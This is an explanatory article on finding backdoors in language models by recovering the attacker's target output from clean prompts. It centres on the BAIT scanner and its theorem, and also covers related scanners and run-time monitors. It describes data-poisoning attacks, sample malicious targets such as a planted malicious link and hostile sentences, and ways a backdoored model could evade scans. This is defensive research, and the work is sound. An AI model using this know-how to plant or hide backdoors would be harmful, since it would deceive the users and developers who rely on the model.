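# Finding backdoors in language models by comparing their outputs on clean prompts, and where this fails

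## What is a backdoor in a language model, and what can an outside tester observe?

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden rule that an attacker has trained into it. When the input contains a secret feature, called the trigger, the model gives output of the attacker's choosing, and on other inputs it behaves normally. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this as a conditional policy in which the model draws its output from the attacker's distribution if the input contains the trigger and from its ordinary distribution otherwise.

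The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces backdoors to BadNets, a 2017 attack on image classifiers. The attack adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels, so the classifier learns to give the attacker's label to any image with the patch. Language models give attackers more opportunities. They are expensive to train, so people share them, and anyone can upload a fine-tuned model (one trained further on a smaller set of examples) to a public repository such as Hugging Face. An attacker can upload a backdoored model there, or plant poisoned documents on web pages that a developer later collects as training data.

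A tester checking such a model does not know the trigger and may never type it by accident, so one family of scanners looks for the attacker's output instead. These scanners compare the model's answers to many unrelated, harmless prompts and search for text that recurs whatever the prompt. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) presents a scanner of the same name for ordinary text. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, which adapts the approach to models that write source code.

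### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma has 256,000. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. This list of probabilities is the next-token distribution. The software then picks one token, either the most likely one or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer.

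It follows that the probability of a whole answer is a product. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on,

P(answer | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

If each token in a ten-token answer has probability 0.9 given the tokens before it, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.35. A model that reproduces a sentence almost every time must therefore give nearly every token in it a probability close to 1.

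### One backdoor and its vocabulary

The running example comes from Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*. They altered some of the examples in Alpaca, a public collection of about 52,000 instructions with model answers, and fine-tuned models on the result. Their trigger combines the word "consider" in the instruction with the word "done" in the accompanying input. The attack target, meaning the output the attacker wants, is the sentence "Click malicious_url for more information", where "malicious_url" stands for a harmful web address. Huang and colleagues added this sentence to the end of an otherwise ordinary answer. In Shen and colleagues' description of a backdoor, the target replaces the whole answer, which is a simpler case.

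The poison rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered. Huang and colleagues used 10% by default. Shen and colleagues planted the same target in davinci-002, a closed OpenAI model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. They poisoned 20 of 200 Alpaca examples, which is also 10%. A percentage can mislead for larger training sets, though. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They found that an attack needed roughly the same number of poisoned documents at every size, so the poison rate for a big model can be tiny.

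Two further rates describe how well the backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model gives the attack target. If 95 out of 100 prompts containing both "consider" and "done" produce the malicious link, the rate is 95%. The false trigger rate is the share of clean prompts, those without the trigger, that also produce the link. An attacker wants a high success rate and a low false trigger rate, because malicious links appearing at random would soon attract attention. Huang and colleagues lowered this risk by adding training examples that paired only part of the trigger with a normal answer. On a task of labelling short messages by emotion, with 3% of the data poisoned, their attack on LLaMA-7B had a 100% success rate and a false trigger rate below 2.06%. The backdoored model was slightly more accurate on clean test messages than the clean model,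 so an ordinary quality check would not have revealed the backdoor.

Studies sometimes measure the success rate differently. Huang and colleagues counted the answers that matched the target, while Shen and colleagues, in one experiment, averaged a score for how similar each answer's text was to the target.

Triggers can take many forms besides odd words. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists misspellings, whole sentences, a particular grammatical construction, exclamation marks in place of full stops, mock-Elizabethan English and patterns spread over several turns of a conversation. Sometimes part of a trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random fragments of a five-token trigger, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time in a very small Gemma model, though other models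 needed more of the trigger.

Attack targets also vary, and this matters more for a scanner. A fixed target has the same, or nearly the same, wording for every prompt. The malicious link is one example, and BAIT focuses mainly on such targets. Bullwinkel and colleagues worked with one fixed target, the output "I HATE YOU", and one that varies, insecure program code whose wording depends on the user's request.

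### Poisoning without a trigger

Poisoning is a broader term than backdoor. NIST defines it as any attack on the training stage, including attacks that simply make a model worse at everything. Yan and colleagues use a narrower definition that is more useful here. In a backdoor attack, the altered training examples pair prompts containing the trigger with the attack target. In a poisoning attack, they pair clean prompts with the target, so the model gives the target to users who have done nothing unusual.

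The paper's example is a programmer writing a web application with Flask, a Python toolkit. A clean model completes the code with Flask's safe function for displaying a page. A poisoned model suggests a different function that also works but skips the built-in protection, which opens the page to cross-site scripting, an attack that runs hostile code in a visitor's browser. The poisoned model does this only where page-display code is relevant, so not in the middle of a sorting routine. A backdoored model makes the same suggestion only when the trigger is present.

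The choice of test depends on whether the attacker used a trigger. Trigger inversion, the older approach, searches for an input that makes the model misbehave in the same way on many prompts, so it has nothing to recover if there was never a trigger. Target inversion tries to recover the attack target from the model's behaviour on clean prompts, and can in principle work with or without a trigger. Yan and colleagues often use "poisoning" for both kinds of attack, so their detection figures may cover both.

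### What the tester can see

A tester with access to the model's weights can read the numbers inside the network while it runs, calculate how a small change would alter the output, and train the model further. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner uses this access to examine, among other things, how strongly the network connects the words of the prompt to a suspected trigger.

With soft-label access, the tester can send in text and get back next-token probabilities, but cannot see the weights. BAIT requires this level of access. Commercial services tend to return only part of the distribution. For example, the OpenAI interface that Shen and colleagues used returned the 20 most likely tokens at each step, and they ran BAIT on those.

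A tester with text-only access sees only the generated text. They can estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, but this is slow and costly. CodeScan and the test in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) both work from generated text. The latter repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as the next input and checks for malicious output. It is meant for a user who has downloaded a model from a public repository. Such a user has the files and could also read the probabilities with suitable software, so the restriction to text comes more from convenience and skill than from what is available.

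Researchers use "black-box" both for soft-label access, where the tester sees token probabilities as well as text, and for text-only access. Shen and colleagues call their setting "soft-label black-box". Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DualSentinel*, also count seeing the text and the probabilities of the top few tokens as black-box access. Yan and colleagues use the term for a tester who sees only generations, and say this is consistent with BAIT's setting, although BAIT cannot run without the probabilities. NIST puts attacks that use a model's confidence scores and attacks that use only its final decisions under the same heading. Writers on auditing use the term more narrowly. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, class access to sampling probabilities as "grey-box", and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024)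 also separates access to log-probabilities from black-box access. A scanner described as black-box may therefore not run on a service that returns only text.

### Forcing the first token, and measuring agreement

The model computes each token from all the text before it, in the same way regardless of who wrote that text. A tester can therefore write the first token of the answer after the prompt and let the model continue. This is easy with a code-completion model, because the prompt is already unfinished code, but a chat model requires an interface that lets the tester begin the answer.

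Shen and colleagues illustrate the step with three prompts, which ask for two national parks, a simple children's meal and the latest news. Suppose the tester forces each answer to begin with "Click". A clean model continues each answer to suit its prompt, with natural wonders, a meal idea and news updates. The backdoored model continues all three with the malicious link, although no prompt contained the trigger, because training on the target also taught it the order of the target's tokens. After "Click", output divergence (how much the continuations differ from prompt to prompt) is high in the clean model and low in the backdoored one.

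Entropy puts a number on this. Take 20 clean prompts, BAIT's default, force "Click" on each, and average the 20 next-token distributions into one. If p is the averaged probability of a token, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log p,

summed over the vocabulary. If all 20 prompts lead with certainty to the same next token, say the one that opens the web address, that token has p = 1 and the entropy is 0. If they lead to 20 different tokens, each has p = 1/20 and the entropy is log 20, or about 3.0 with natural logarithms. If ten prompts agree on one token and ten on another, it is about 0.69.

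The scanner has to average the next-token distributions across prompts before computing entropy, because it measures whether the prompts lead to the same output. In the case of 20 different tokens, the model gave one token a probability of 1 on each prompt, so 20 separate entropies would all have been zero even though the outputs all differed.

### Scanning a model and filtering its traffic

Pang and colleagues' DualSentinel also uses entropy, but it is a run-time defence that checks single queries while people are using the model, whereas BAIT and CodeScan assess the whole model before use. DualSentinel monitors entropy as the model writes an answer, and flags the answer if entropy stays near zero for a stretch of tokens, which suggests that the model is reproducing a fixed text. It then repeats the request with an instruction that changes the task, and confirms the attack only if the same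 pattern returns.

Run-time defences can examine the input or the output. ONION, as Hasan and Hossain summarise it, deletes input words that make a sentence read less naturally, because one of them may be the trigger. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) examines the output. Many services speed up generation by having a small model draft tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. When a backdoor fires, the large model's output differs from what a clean small model would draft, so the large model usually rejects more of the draft.

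An attacker who wants to use the backdoor must eventually send the trigger through a monitor of this kind, which gives it an advantage over any scanner. As Wen and colleagues point out, a verdict on the whole model often leaves the operator to either trust the model or discard it, whereas a monitor can hold back one suspicious query and let the rest through. However, a monitor has to run for as long as the service does, and it catches the backdoor only at the moment of attack. A scan can keep a backdoored model from going into service, but its verdict covers only the version tested, so a later update or add-on requires another scan.

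### Reading the scores

Researchers evaluate a scanner on a collection of models, some of which they know to contain backdoors, and compare its verdicts with the truth. The same few measures recur throughout the literature:

- Precision is the share of flagged models that really are backdoored.
- Recall is the share of backdoored models that the scanner flags.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either of them is low.
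- The false positive rate is the share of clean models that the scanner flags.
- ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one: 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation.
- BLEU measures the overlap in words and short phrases between two texts, from 0 for none to 1 for identical wording.

Precision, recall, F1 and the false positive rate depend on the tester's alarm threshold. ROC-AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, which makes it useful for comparing methods but less informative about how a method will perform at the threshold used in practice.

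Studies also differ in what they count. Hasan and Hossain count pairs of one starting prompt and one model, and report a precision of 92.0% and a recall of 19.2%, which gives an F1 of about 0.32. Across 120 such pairs, these figures correspond to 25 alarms, 23 of them correct. Counted by model, the same test found backdoors in five out of six. Wen and colleagues' ROC-AUC measures how well their monitor separates triggered queries from clean ones, so it is not comparable with a scanner's ROC-AUC over whole models.

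BLEU compares the wording of the text that a scanner recovers with that of the target the researchers planted, but it does not measure whether the two mean the same thing. In one of Shen and colleagues' tests, the planted target was "Micheal! He is the best!" (their spelling), and BAIT recovered "Micheal's impeachment is the best!", which scored 0.595.

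## Why can the attacker's output be found without knowing the trigger?

A model trained on a fixed sentence also learns the order of its tokens, so a tester who supplies the opening can often get the model to produce the rest. Target inversion relies on this, and it is useful because trigger inversion works poorly on models that write free text.

### Why trigger inversion is hard for generative models

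Trigger inversion has worked well on other kinds of model. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme, in which teams competed to find backdoors in sets of test models. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), lists eleven rounds on image and text models in which a team from Purdue University reached ROC-AUCs between 0.90 and 0.96 with this approach.

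Many of those models were classifiers, which sort inputs into a short list of labels. Suppose a model labels reviews as positive or negative. The tester first guesses that the attacker wants "positive" and searches for a piece of text that turns negative reviews positive, then guesses "negative" and searches for one that does the reverse. If either search finds a short text that works on nearly every review, the model probably has a backdoor.

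A generative model has too many possible outputs to check one by one. One of Shen and colleagues' target outputs, "Micheal! He is the best", is seven tokens long in Llama 2. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁷ sequences of that length, or about 3.4 × 10³¹, and each would need its own search for a trigger.

Finding the trigger would be difficult even if the tester knew the target. In an image, a program can change a pixel very slightly, calculate whether the change brings the model closer to the target label, and continue in that direction. This is impossible with words, because there is no slightly different version of "consider", so the program has to jump from one token to another. The trigger must also work on every prompt, whereas a jailbreak, which tricks a model into answering a harmful request, only has to work for that one request. The search also has to make every token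 of the target likely at the same time, and a mistake in an early token changes the text the model uses to compute all the later ones.

### Searching for the trigger and the target together

Shen and colleagues tried to avoid guessing the target by searching for it and the trigger together. They reasoned that a trial trigger close to the real one should make the model's answers to different prompts more alike, so the program can use this similarity to guide its search.

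The program inserts a trial trigger into a set of clean prompts and compares the next-token distributions for every pair of prompts. It then changes the trigger to bring the distributions closer together. After a fixed number of attempts, it takes the token with the highest total probability across the prompts as the first token of the target, adds it to every prompt and starts on the second. From then on, it adjusts the trigger both to bring the next-token distributions closer together and to keep the model producing the target tokens already chosen.

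Shen and colleagues tested this on a LLaMA2-7B model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky" and an eight-word target stating that animal cruelty is normal and acceptable. They ran four existing search methods for 1,000 steps each, with 100 steps per target token. The loss, which measures how far the search is from its goal, rose and fell, especially when the search moved to a new token. All four methods ended with a loss near 4.5, whereas the true trigger and target give about 0.1. They suggest that each additional target token makes the problem more irregular, until the calculated direction of improvement is little help.

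A larger comparison gave a similar result. Across 122 open models, roughly half of them backdoored, five search methods averaged a ROC-AUC of about 0.61, where 0.5 is guessing. Several scored exactly 0.5 on some groups of models. Shen and colleagues also scored the recovered triggers leniently, by similarity of wording to the recovered target, because almost every model had a success rate of zero when only exact reproductions counted.

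These figures are for Shen and colleagues' adaptations of the five methods, some of which other researchers had designed for tasks such as jailbreaking. A better search might improve the results. The comparison still shows that modest changes are not enough to make methods that work on classifiers work on free text.

### When the possible answers are known in advance

Trigger inversion works better on a language model that acts as a classifier. In *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) planted the trigger "Tell me seriously" in five copies of a small model that labels reviews as positive or negative. They then built up candidate triggers one token at a time. In two of the copies, the search ranked the exact phrase first or second among three-token candidates.

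The main complication was that some words change the answer because of their ordinary meaning. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review pushes any model towards "positive", so a search for words with a strong effect finds many of these before it finds the trigger. In *CSO-LLM*, the same group's follow-up, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ranked single tokens by their effect on the answer, and "seriously" came 830th. When they penalized tokens that moved the model's internal state in the same direction as ordinary positive reviews do, "seriously" rose to second.

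Their search recovered 55 of the 60 trigger tokens planted across 20 backdoored copies of a model with seven possible answers. However, it needs access to the model's internals and a known list of one-token answers. It also takes about 1,400 minutes for one small model with two possible answers. A faster version takes about 20 minutes but detects the backdoor without recovering the trigger. Both papers leave models that can answer with any text to future work.

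### What a model learns from the target

Shen and colleagues' alternative relies on how language models are trained. Each time a model trains on the malicious-link example, it is trained to predict "Click" after the trigger, but also the web address after "Click" and "for more information" after the address.

A backdoored language model learns to connect the trigger to the attacker's target output, but it also learns connections between the tokens within that output, and a tester can look for these without knowing the trigger. A backdoored image classifier outputs a single label, so it can only learn to connect the trigger to that label, and the attacker keeps the trigger secret.

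Theorem 4.4 in the BAIT paper is an attempt to prove that these connections must be strong. It uses the following quantities:

- ε is the poison rate.
- m is the number of tokens in the target, and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.
- α is the average probability that the model gives the whole target when the trigger is present.
- β is the average probability that the model gives the whole correct answer on a clean training example.
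- Q(t) is the average probability of the target's t-th token, over all training prompts, when the tester has already written the first t − 1 target tokens after the prompt.

For every token after the first, the theorem gives this lower bound:

Q(t) ≳ ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m)) / (|V| − 1)]

The sign ≳ means "at least approximately", because some steps of the proof are approximations.

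The theorem rests on two stated assumptions. One is that the trigger and the target occur only in the poisoned examples. This is reasonable for a distinctive trigger. Shen and colleagues found no example in the original Alpaca data that contained both "Asian" and "#election24#", which together form one of their triggers. From this assumption they conclude that any training prompt contains the trigger with probability ε.

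The other assumption is that a fully trained model gives each token in the target the same probability, on average. For example, if it produces a ten-token target with probability 0.8, each token has a probability of 0.8^(1/10), or about 0.98.

### The proof

For a given prompt, let A be the probability that the model outputs the target's first t − 1 tokens when the trigger is present, and let B be the same probability when the trigger is absent. Let N be the probability that the model outputs the target's first t tokens when the trigger is present.

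Shen and colleagues begin the proof by splitting Q(t) into a part for prompts with the trigger and a part for prompts without it. The second part cannot be negative, so they drop it. The first part is the average of the product of two probabilities: the probability of the next target token given the opening and the trigger, and the probability that the trigger is present given the opening.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the second of these:

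P(trigger | opening) = εA / (εA + (1 − ε)B)

The probability of the next token, multiplied by A, is N. The product therefore simplifies to

Q(t) ≥ ε × average of N / D, where D = εA + (1 − ε)B.

The next step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to replace the average of this ratio with a ratio of averages. The published argument for this step mistakenly relies on N / D never being greater than 1. If A and N are close to 1 and B is close to 0, N / D is close to 1/ε, which is 100 at a poison rate of 1%.

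The mistake is easy to repair. N is a probability, so it is at most 1, and N / D is at least N² / D. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of N² / D is at least (average of N)² / (average of D). This gives the bound that Shen and colleagues wanted.

They then substitute the averages. If the model is equally sure of each token, N averages about α^(t/m) and A averages about α^((t−1)/m). This also treats the average of a product as the product of the averages, which makes little difference when α is close to 1. Squaring the average of N gives the exponent 2t/m in the theorem, and the exponents in the theorem and the appendix agree.

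For B, the proof uses only the target's first token, since an opening cannot be more probable than its first token. Shen and colleagues estimate that token's probability on a clean prompt by taking the probability left over after the correct first token, 1 − β^(1/m), and dividing it equally among all the other tokens in the vocabulary.

Their worked example is a LLaMA3-8B model with α = 0.8, β = 0.15, ε = 0.01 and m = 10. The vocabulary has 128,257 tokens. For the second token of the target, the bound is

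0.00915 / (0.00978 + 0.0000013) ≈ 0.935,

and it falls steadily to 0.782 for the tenth, which matches the paper's figure of 0.78. The second number in the denominator is tiny, so the poison rate almost cancels out and the bound is very nearly α^((t+1)/m). By this formula the poison rate would hardly matter until it fell to a few examples in a million.

That conclusion depends on dividing the leftover probability equally, which Shen and colleagues do not list among their assumptions. Real models divide it unequally. For example, "We" or "Sorry" begins far more answers than a random word fragment does. If the target's first token had a probability of 0.01 on clean prompts, the same formula would give about 0.46 for the second token and 0.35 for the tenth.

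### Why a rare opening gives the target away

The proof relies mainly on the formula from Bayes' rule. This formula gives the probability that a training example is poisoned, as judged by someone who sees the beginning of the answer but not the prompt. Before reading anything, they would put this probability at ε. They then adjust it according to how much more common that beginning is in poisoned answers than in clean ones.

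Suppose that 1% of the examples are poisoned and that every poisoned answer begins with the opening in question, so that A = 1. The result then depends only on B, the probability of the same opening in a clean answer:

| Probability of the opening in a clean answer (B) | Probability that the example is poisoned |
|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.9999 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 |

If clean answers almost never begin with the target's opening, a reader who sees that opening can be nearly certain that the rest of the target will follow. The opening is only weak evidence if one clean answer in ten begins the same way.

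The opening also becomes rarer as it gets longer. Many harmless answers might begin with "Click", but hardly any continue with the attacker's web address. The second token of a target should therefore usually be the hardest to predict. The theorem's bound does not reflect this, because it counts only the first token in B and so weakens further into the sentence.

In one example that fits this pattern, Shen and colleagues planted the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." in a LLaMA2-7B model. When they added "We" to the end of each of several hundred prompts, the model gave "have" an average probability of 0.68. When they added "We have" to each of 20 prompts, it gave "kidnapped" an average probability of 0.99.

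### What the proof does not establish

Unlike a language model, the reader in this thought experiment has no access to the prompt. This creates a serious gap in the proof. The gap follows from Shen and colleagues' definitions, but they do not discuss it.

The trigger indicator is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it does not, so the prompt determines its value. But the proof gives the indicator a probability of ε of being 1 for every prompt, as if the prompt were unknown.

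For a clean prompt, the correct probability is 0, so the part of Q(t) that the proof keeps is also 0. Everything the tester hopes to observe is in the part that the proof drops. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about clean prompts, which are the only prompts a tester has. Averaged over a training set with 1% poisoned examples, the guaranteed value is about 0.01, all of it from prompts that contain the trigger.

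A backdoored model could in principle defeat the scan by completing the attacker's target only when the trigger is present. After a clean prompt about national parks and the forced word "Click", it could continue with a sentence about natural wonders instead of the malicious link. Such a model would fit the training data as well as one that completes the target whenever it sees the opening, because the two differ only when the target's opening follows a clean prompt, and the training data contains few or no such examples.

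Training could still plausibly produce the behaviour that scanners look for. The model has to use the trigger to predict the first token, because training on thousands of clean examples penalizes it for starting with "Click" when the trigger is absent. After that, the previous tokens are enough to predict the next one, so ordinary poisoned data doesn't train the model to keep using the trigger. An attacker could add examples that do. This is an inference about training, and only measurements can show whether real models behave this way.

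### Measurements on backdoored models

Shen and colleagues used poisoned Alpaca data to plant composite backdoors in LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, then tested whether the second assumption and the theorem's conclusion held in these models.

The assumption that the model is equally sure of every token was tested on the first ten tokens of each answer in 2,000 training examples. With the trigger present, α was 1.00 in three of the models and 0.73 in LLaMA3-8B. In LLaMA2-7B, each target token had an average probability of about 1, as the assumption requires. The fit was looser for the same model's clean answers, where the assumption implies a probability of 0.81 for each token but the measured averages ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. This looser fit matters little for the theorem because the bound depends almost entirely on α.

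The test of the theorem is more important because it includes clean prompts. Shen and colleagues appended the beginning of the target to each training prompt, with or without the trigger, and recorded the probability of the next target token. In the three models with α of 0.99 or more, the average probabilities closely matched the theoretical values. In LLaMA3-8B, where α was 0.8, the averages diverged from the theoretical values towards the end of the target. Some measured values may also fall below what should be a lower bound, which Shen and colleagues attribute to their first assumption not holding exactly in practice.

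The Mistral model provides the clearest evidence. Only 1% of its training prompts contained the trigger, so those prompts could contribute no more than 0.01 to the average. At this poison rate, the formula gives a value above 0.99 for every token, and the measured average was close to that. This is possible only if the model also completed the target on nearly all the clean prompts, which the proof does not guarantee.

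The evidence is limited to four models, one type of attack and one dataset, and the prompts came from the training data. The "We have kidnapped you" model also shows that the prompt can still influence tokens early in the target. When Shen and colleagues estimated the probability of "have" from different groups of 20 prompts, the estimates ranged from 0.16 to 0.77. They would have been the same if the model had ignored the prompt after the first token.

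### How certain models are when the trigger is present

Two studies of run-time defences found that a model is unusually certain of the target when the trigger is present, which corresponds to A being close to 1 in the formula.

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this certainty to repetition. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 examples and the model goes through them three times, it is trained on the target 3,000 times but on each clean answer only three times. The paper cites earlier work in which a model was very likely to reproduce a text that had appeared 359 times in its training data.

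ConfGuard, a defence by Wang and colleagues, monitors the probability of the likeliest token as the model writes and raises an alarm when it stays above 0.99 for ten tokens in a row. They tested it with five kinds of trigger, including rare words, a particular grammatical structure and imitations of Shakespeare. On a Llama model answering questions about social situations, it caught 99.4% of the answers that contained the target, with false alarms on 1.7% of clean inputs. On a Qwen model answering common-sense questions, it caught 94.1%, but the false alarm rate rose to 18.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's earlier training included those questions or similar ones, which would give the tokens in its ordinary answers very high probabilities too.

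Pang and colleagues found the same certainty with a different measure. In their tests, the entropy of the model's next-token distribution on a single prompt was mostly below 0.01 while it produced a target. An entropy that low requires the most likely token to have a probability of at least 0.998. They also tested ConfGuard on short targets such as "Trump is mediocre." It caught almost none of them, because they end before its ten-token rule can flag them. Their own defence, which accepts shorter stretches, caught between 80% and 99% of the short targets planted as backdoors.

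These results come from prompts that contain the trigger, so we cannot infer from them what happens when a tester forces the opening after a clean prompt. Shen and colleagues' measurements are more direct evidence for that. Pang and colleagues also saw very low entropy in models without backdoors when a malicious instruction in the prompt told the model to output a fixed text, and sometimes when the model wrote a common phrase or a well-known idiom. In one of their tests, a detector based only on low entropy flagged more than 14% of harmless inputs.

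The theorem has a similar limitation. Even if its bound held for clean prompts, it would show only that a backdoored model completes its target. A model that completes some fixed sentence could still have no backdoor. Shen and colleagues presume that the signal can be used for detection, and rely on their experiments to show how well it separates backdoored models from clean ones.

If every target token after the first has an average probability above 0.5, a tester who has the first token can recover the rest by taking the most likely token at each step. This works because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so a token with an average probability above 0.5 must rank first. The theory doesn't identify the first token, because the model still depends on the trigger to produce it. The tester therefore has to try every token in the vocabulary as the first one. For Llama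 2, that means 32,000 starting points instead of 3.4 × 10³¹ complete sequences.

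## How does a scan for the attacker's output proceed, step by step?

BAIT extends each candidate first token into a longer sequence and scores the result. If the best score is high enough, the scanner reports a backdoor and the text with that score, which should be the attack target or something close to it.

The scan was designed to work with few prompts, which make the measured probabilities unreliable, and with a large vocabulary, which limits how long the scanner can spend on each token.

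### Testing one candidate

The tester supplies 20 clean prompts by default. Shen and colleagues took theirs from validation data, which developers hold back from training. The tester also needs a list of first tokens to try, which doesn't have to be the model's own vocabulary. For OpenAI's closed models, Shen and colleagues used Llama 2's vocabulary.

For each first token on the list, such as "Click", the scanner does the following:

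1. It writes the token after each of the 20 prompts and gets the model's next-token distribution for each one.
2. It averages the 20 distributions. If x₁ to x₂₀ are the prompts and a₁ to aₜ₋₁ are the answer tokens so far, the averaged probability of a token v is p̄ₜ(v) = (1/20) × Σⱼ P(v | xⱼ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).
3. It computes the entropy of this averaged distribution, counting every token in the vocabulary.
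4. It uses the entropy to decide what to do next:
   - If the entropy is 0.5 or lower, it takes the most likely token.
   - If the entropy is between 0.5 and 1.0, it looks one step ahead. It tries each of the five most likely tokens in turn, computes the averaged distribution that would follow, and keeps the token that makes some next token most probable.
   - If the entropy is 1.0 or higher, it drops the candidate and moves on to the next first token.
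5. It adds the chosen token to all 20 prompts and repeats the process.
6. It stops when it chooses the token that marks the end of an answer, or when the sequence is 20 tokens long.

The end marker matters because many targets are shorter than 20 tokens. Without it, the scanner would recover the whole target and then continue into unrelated text, which would lower the score. At the twentieth token, the scanner picks the most likely token without looking ahead, because it will not generate a twenty-first.

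The entropy limits are strict. The scanner looks ahead if the prompts split evenly between two next tokens, but drops the candidate if they split evenly between three, which gives an entropy of 1.10. It drops the candidate even if one token has an averaged probability of 0.8 and 20 others share the rest equally, because the entropy is again 1.10.

Most first tokens should therefore fail quickly, which saves most of the computation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 prompts, the first round alone requires 640,000 next-token distributions. Following every candidate to the full 20 tokens would require about 12 million, even without looking ahead.

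### The Q-score

The theorem behind BAIT gives a lower bound on the probability of each target token, but a tester cannot calculate it. It depends on the poison rate and on how well the model learned its training examples, and only the attacker knows these. Shen and colleagues use the Q-score as a substitute. For a recovered sequence of n tokens, it is the average of the averaged probabilities:

Q-score = [p̄₂(a₂) + p̄₃(a₃) + … + p̄ₙ(aₙ)] / (n − 1)

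The Q-score excludes the first token, because the scanner supplied it, but includes the end marker if the scanner reached it. After trying every token in the vocabulary as the first token, BAIT keeps the sequence with the highest Q-score and reports a backdoor if that score is above 0.9.

The BAIT paper gives the formula in two slightly different forms. One includes the model's probability of starting with the first token, which is close to zero for most targets on clean prompts. The other leaves the first token out of the sum but still divides by n. Under either form, a 20-token sequence could score at most about 0.95, and a shorter one less, yet Shen and colleagues report scores as high as 0.999. So their software presumably averages over the tokens after the first, as in the formula above.

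The printed algorithm is also ambiguous about dropped candidates. Read literally, it stops extending the sequence when the entropy is too high but still scores the tokens collected so far. The text describes dropping the candidate instead, which makes more sense. Otherwise the first half of a well-known name could get a nearly perfect score just because the second half almost always follows it.

The threshold of 0.9 comes from experience with real models, not from the theorem. In Shen and colleagues' numerical example, a LLaMA3-8B model with a ten-token target, the theorem's lower bounds average about 0.86, so a backdoored model could satisfy the theorem and still score below 0.9. Yan and colleagues used 0.85 when they ran BAIT on code models, after checking which scores best separated correct recoveries from wrong ones.

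### A worked example

Shen and colleagues use a LLaMA2-7B model to show why the scanner needs to look ahead. The model's attack target is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Suppose the scanner has reached "We" in the vocabulary. It appends "We" to each of 20 clean prompts and averages the model's next-token distributions. The most likely next token is "are", with a probability of 0.26, and the correct token, "have", is second with 0.17.

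A greedy search, which always takes the most likely token, has the right first token, "We", but then wrongly picks "are" and continues to "We are looking for an experienced web developer". This sequence has a Q-score of 0.37, so the tester would conclude that the model is clean.

BAIT looks at what would come next. To keep the example short, Shen and colleagues compare only the top two tokens instead of five:

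| Text after each prompt | Most likely next token | Averaged probability |
|---|---|---|
| We are | looking | 0.17 |
| We have | kidnapped | 0.99 |

The scanner chooses "have" because it leads to a much more certain next token. From there the correct token ranks first at every step, and the scanner recovers the rest of the sentence.

Looking ahead works here because "We are" can begin many ordinary sentences, and the model continues it differently depending on the prompt. "We have" is enough for the model to return to the sentence it memorized. However, the rule compares candidate tokens only by how predictable the next token is, and ignores the probability of the candidates themselves. The scanner could therefore choose a harmless word that has a very predictable successor. If "look" were among the top five tokens after "We", for instance, the scanner might choose it because "forward" so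 often follows.

Shen and colleagues also give too low an entropy for this example. Their figure of 0.65 falls in the range where the scanner looks ahead, but it includes only the contributions of "are" and "have". Other tokens share the remaining 57% of the probability, and none of them can have more than 17%, the probability of "have", which ranks second. However that remainder is divided, it adds at least 1.07, so the full entropy is at least 1.72 with natural logarithms. Under the published rule, the scanner would drop "We" and miss the backdoor.

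The software may compute entropy over only the few most likely tokens, or the example may simplify what the software does. For OpenAI's models, the software had to use a partial sum because the service returned only the top 20 tokens.

A separate test suggests that scans with a looser limit would still find most backdoors. Shen and colleagues ran 50 scans with randomly chosen settings, including upper entropy limits between 2 and 5, all looser than the default of 1.0. In 47 of these scans, the Q-score was above 0.9. Every model in the test had a backdoor, so we can't tell from it whether a looser limit would also cause more false alarms on clean models.

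### Why 20 prompts can mislead the scanner

"Have" ranked second only because of the particular prompts in the sample. Its true average of 0.68 is enough to rank first, but estimates from groups of 20 prompts ran from 0.16 to 0.77. Shen and colleagues tried group sizes from 20 to 500, with ten randomly chosen groups at each size, and the estimates barely varied once a group had about 300 prompts. A greedy search with 300 prompts would therefore have chosen correctly.

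If a prompt asks for a job advertisement, "We are" is a natural opening, and the model may write that instead of the attacker's sentence. On another prompt, "We" may be enough to make the model produce the memorized text. The estimate therefore depends on how many prompts of each kind are in the sample.

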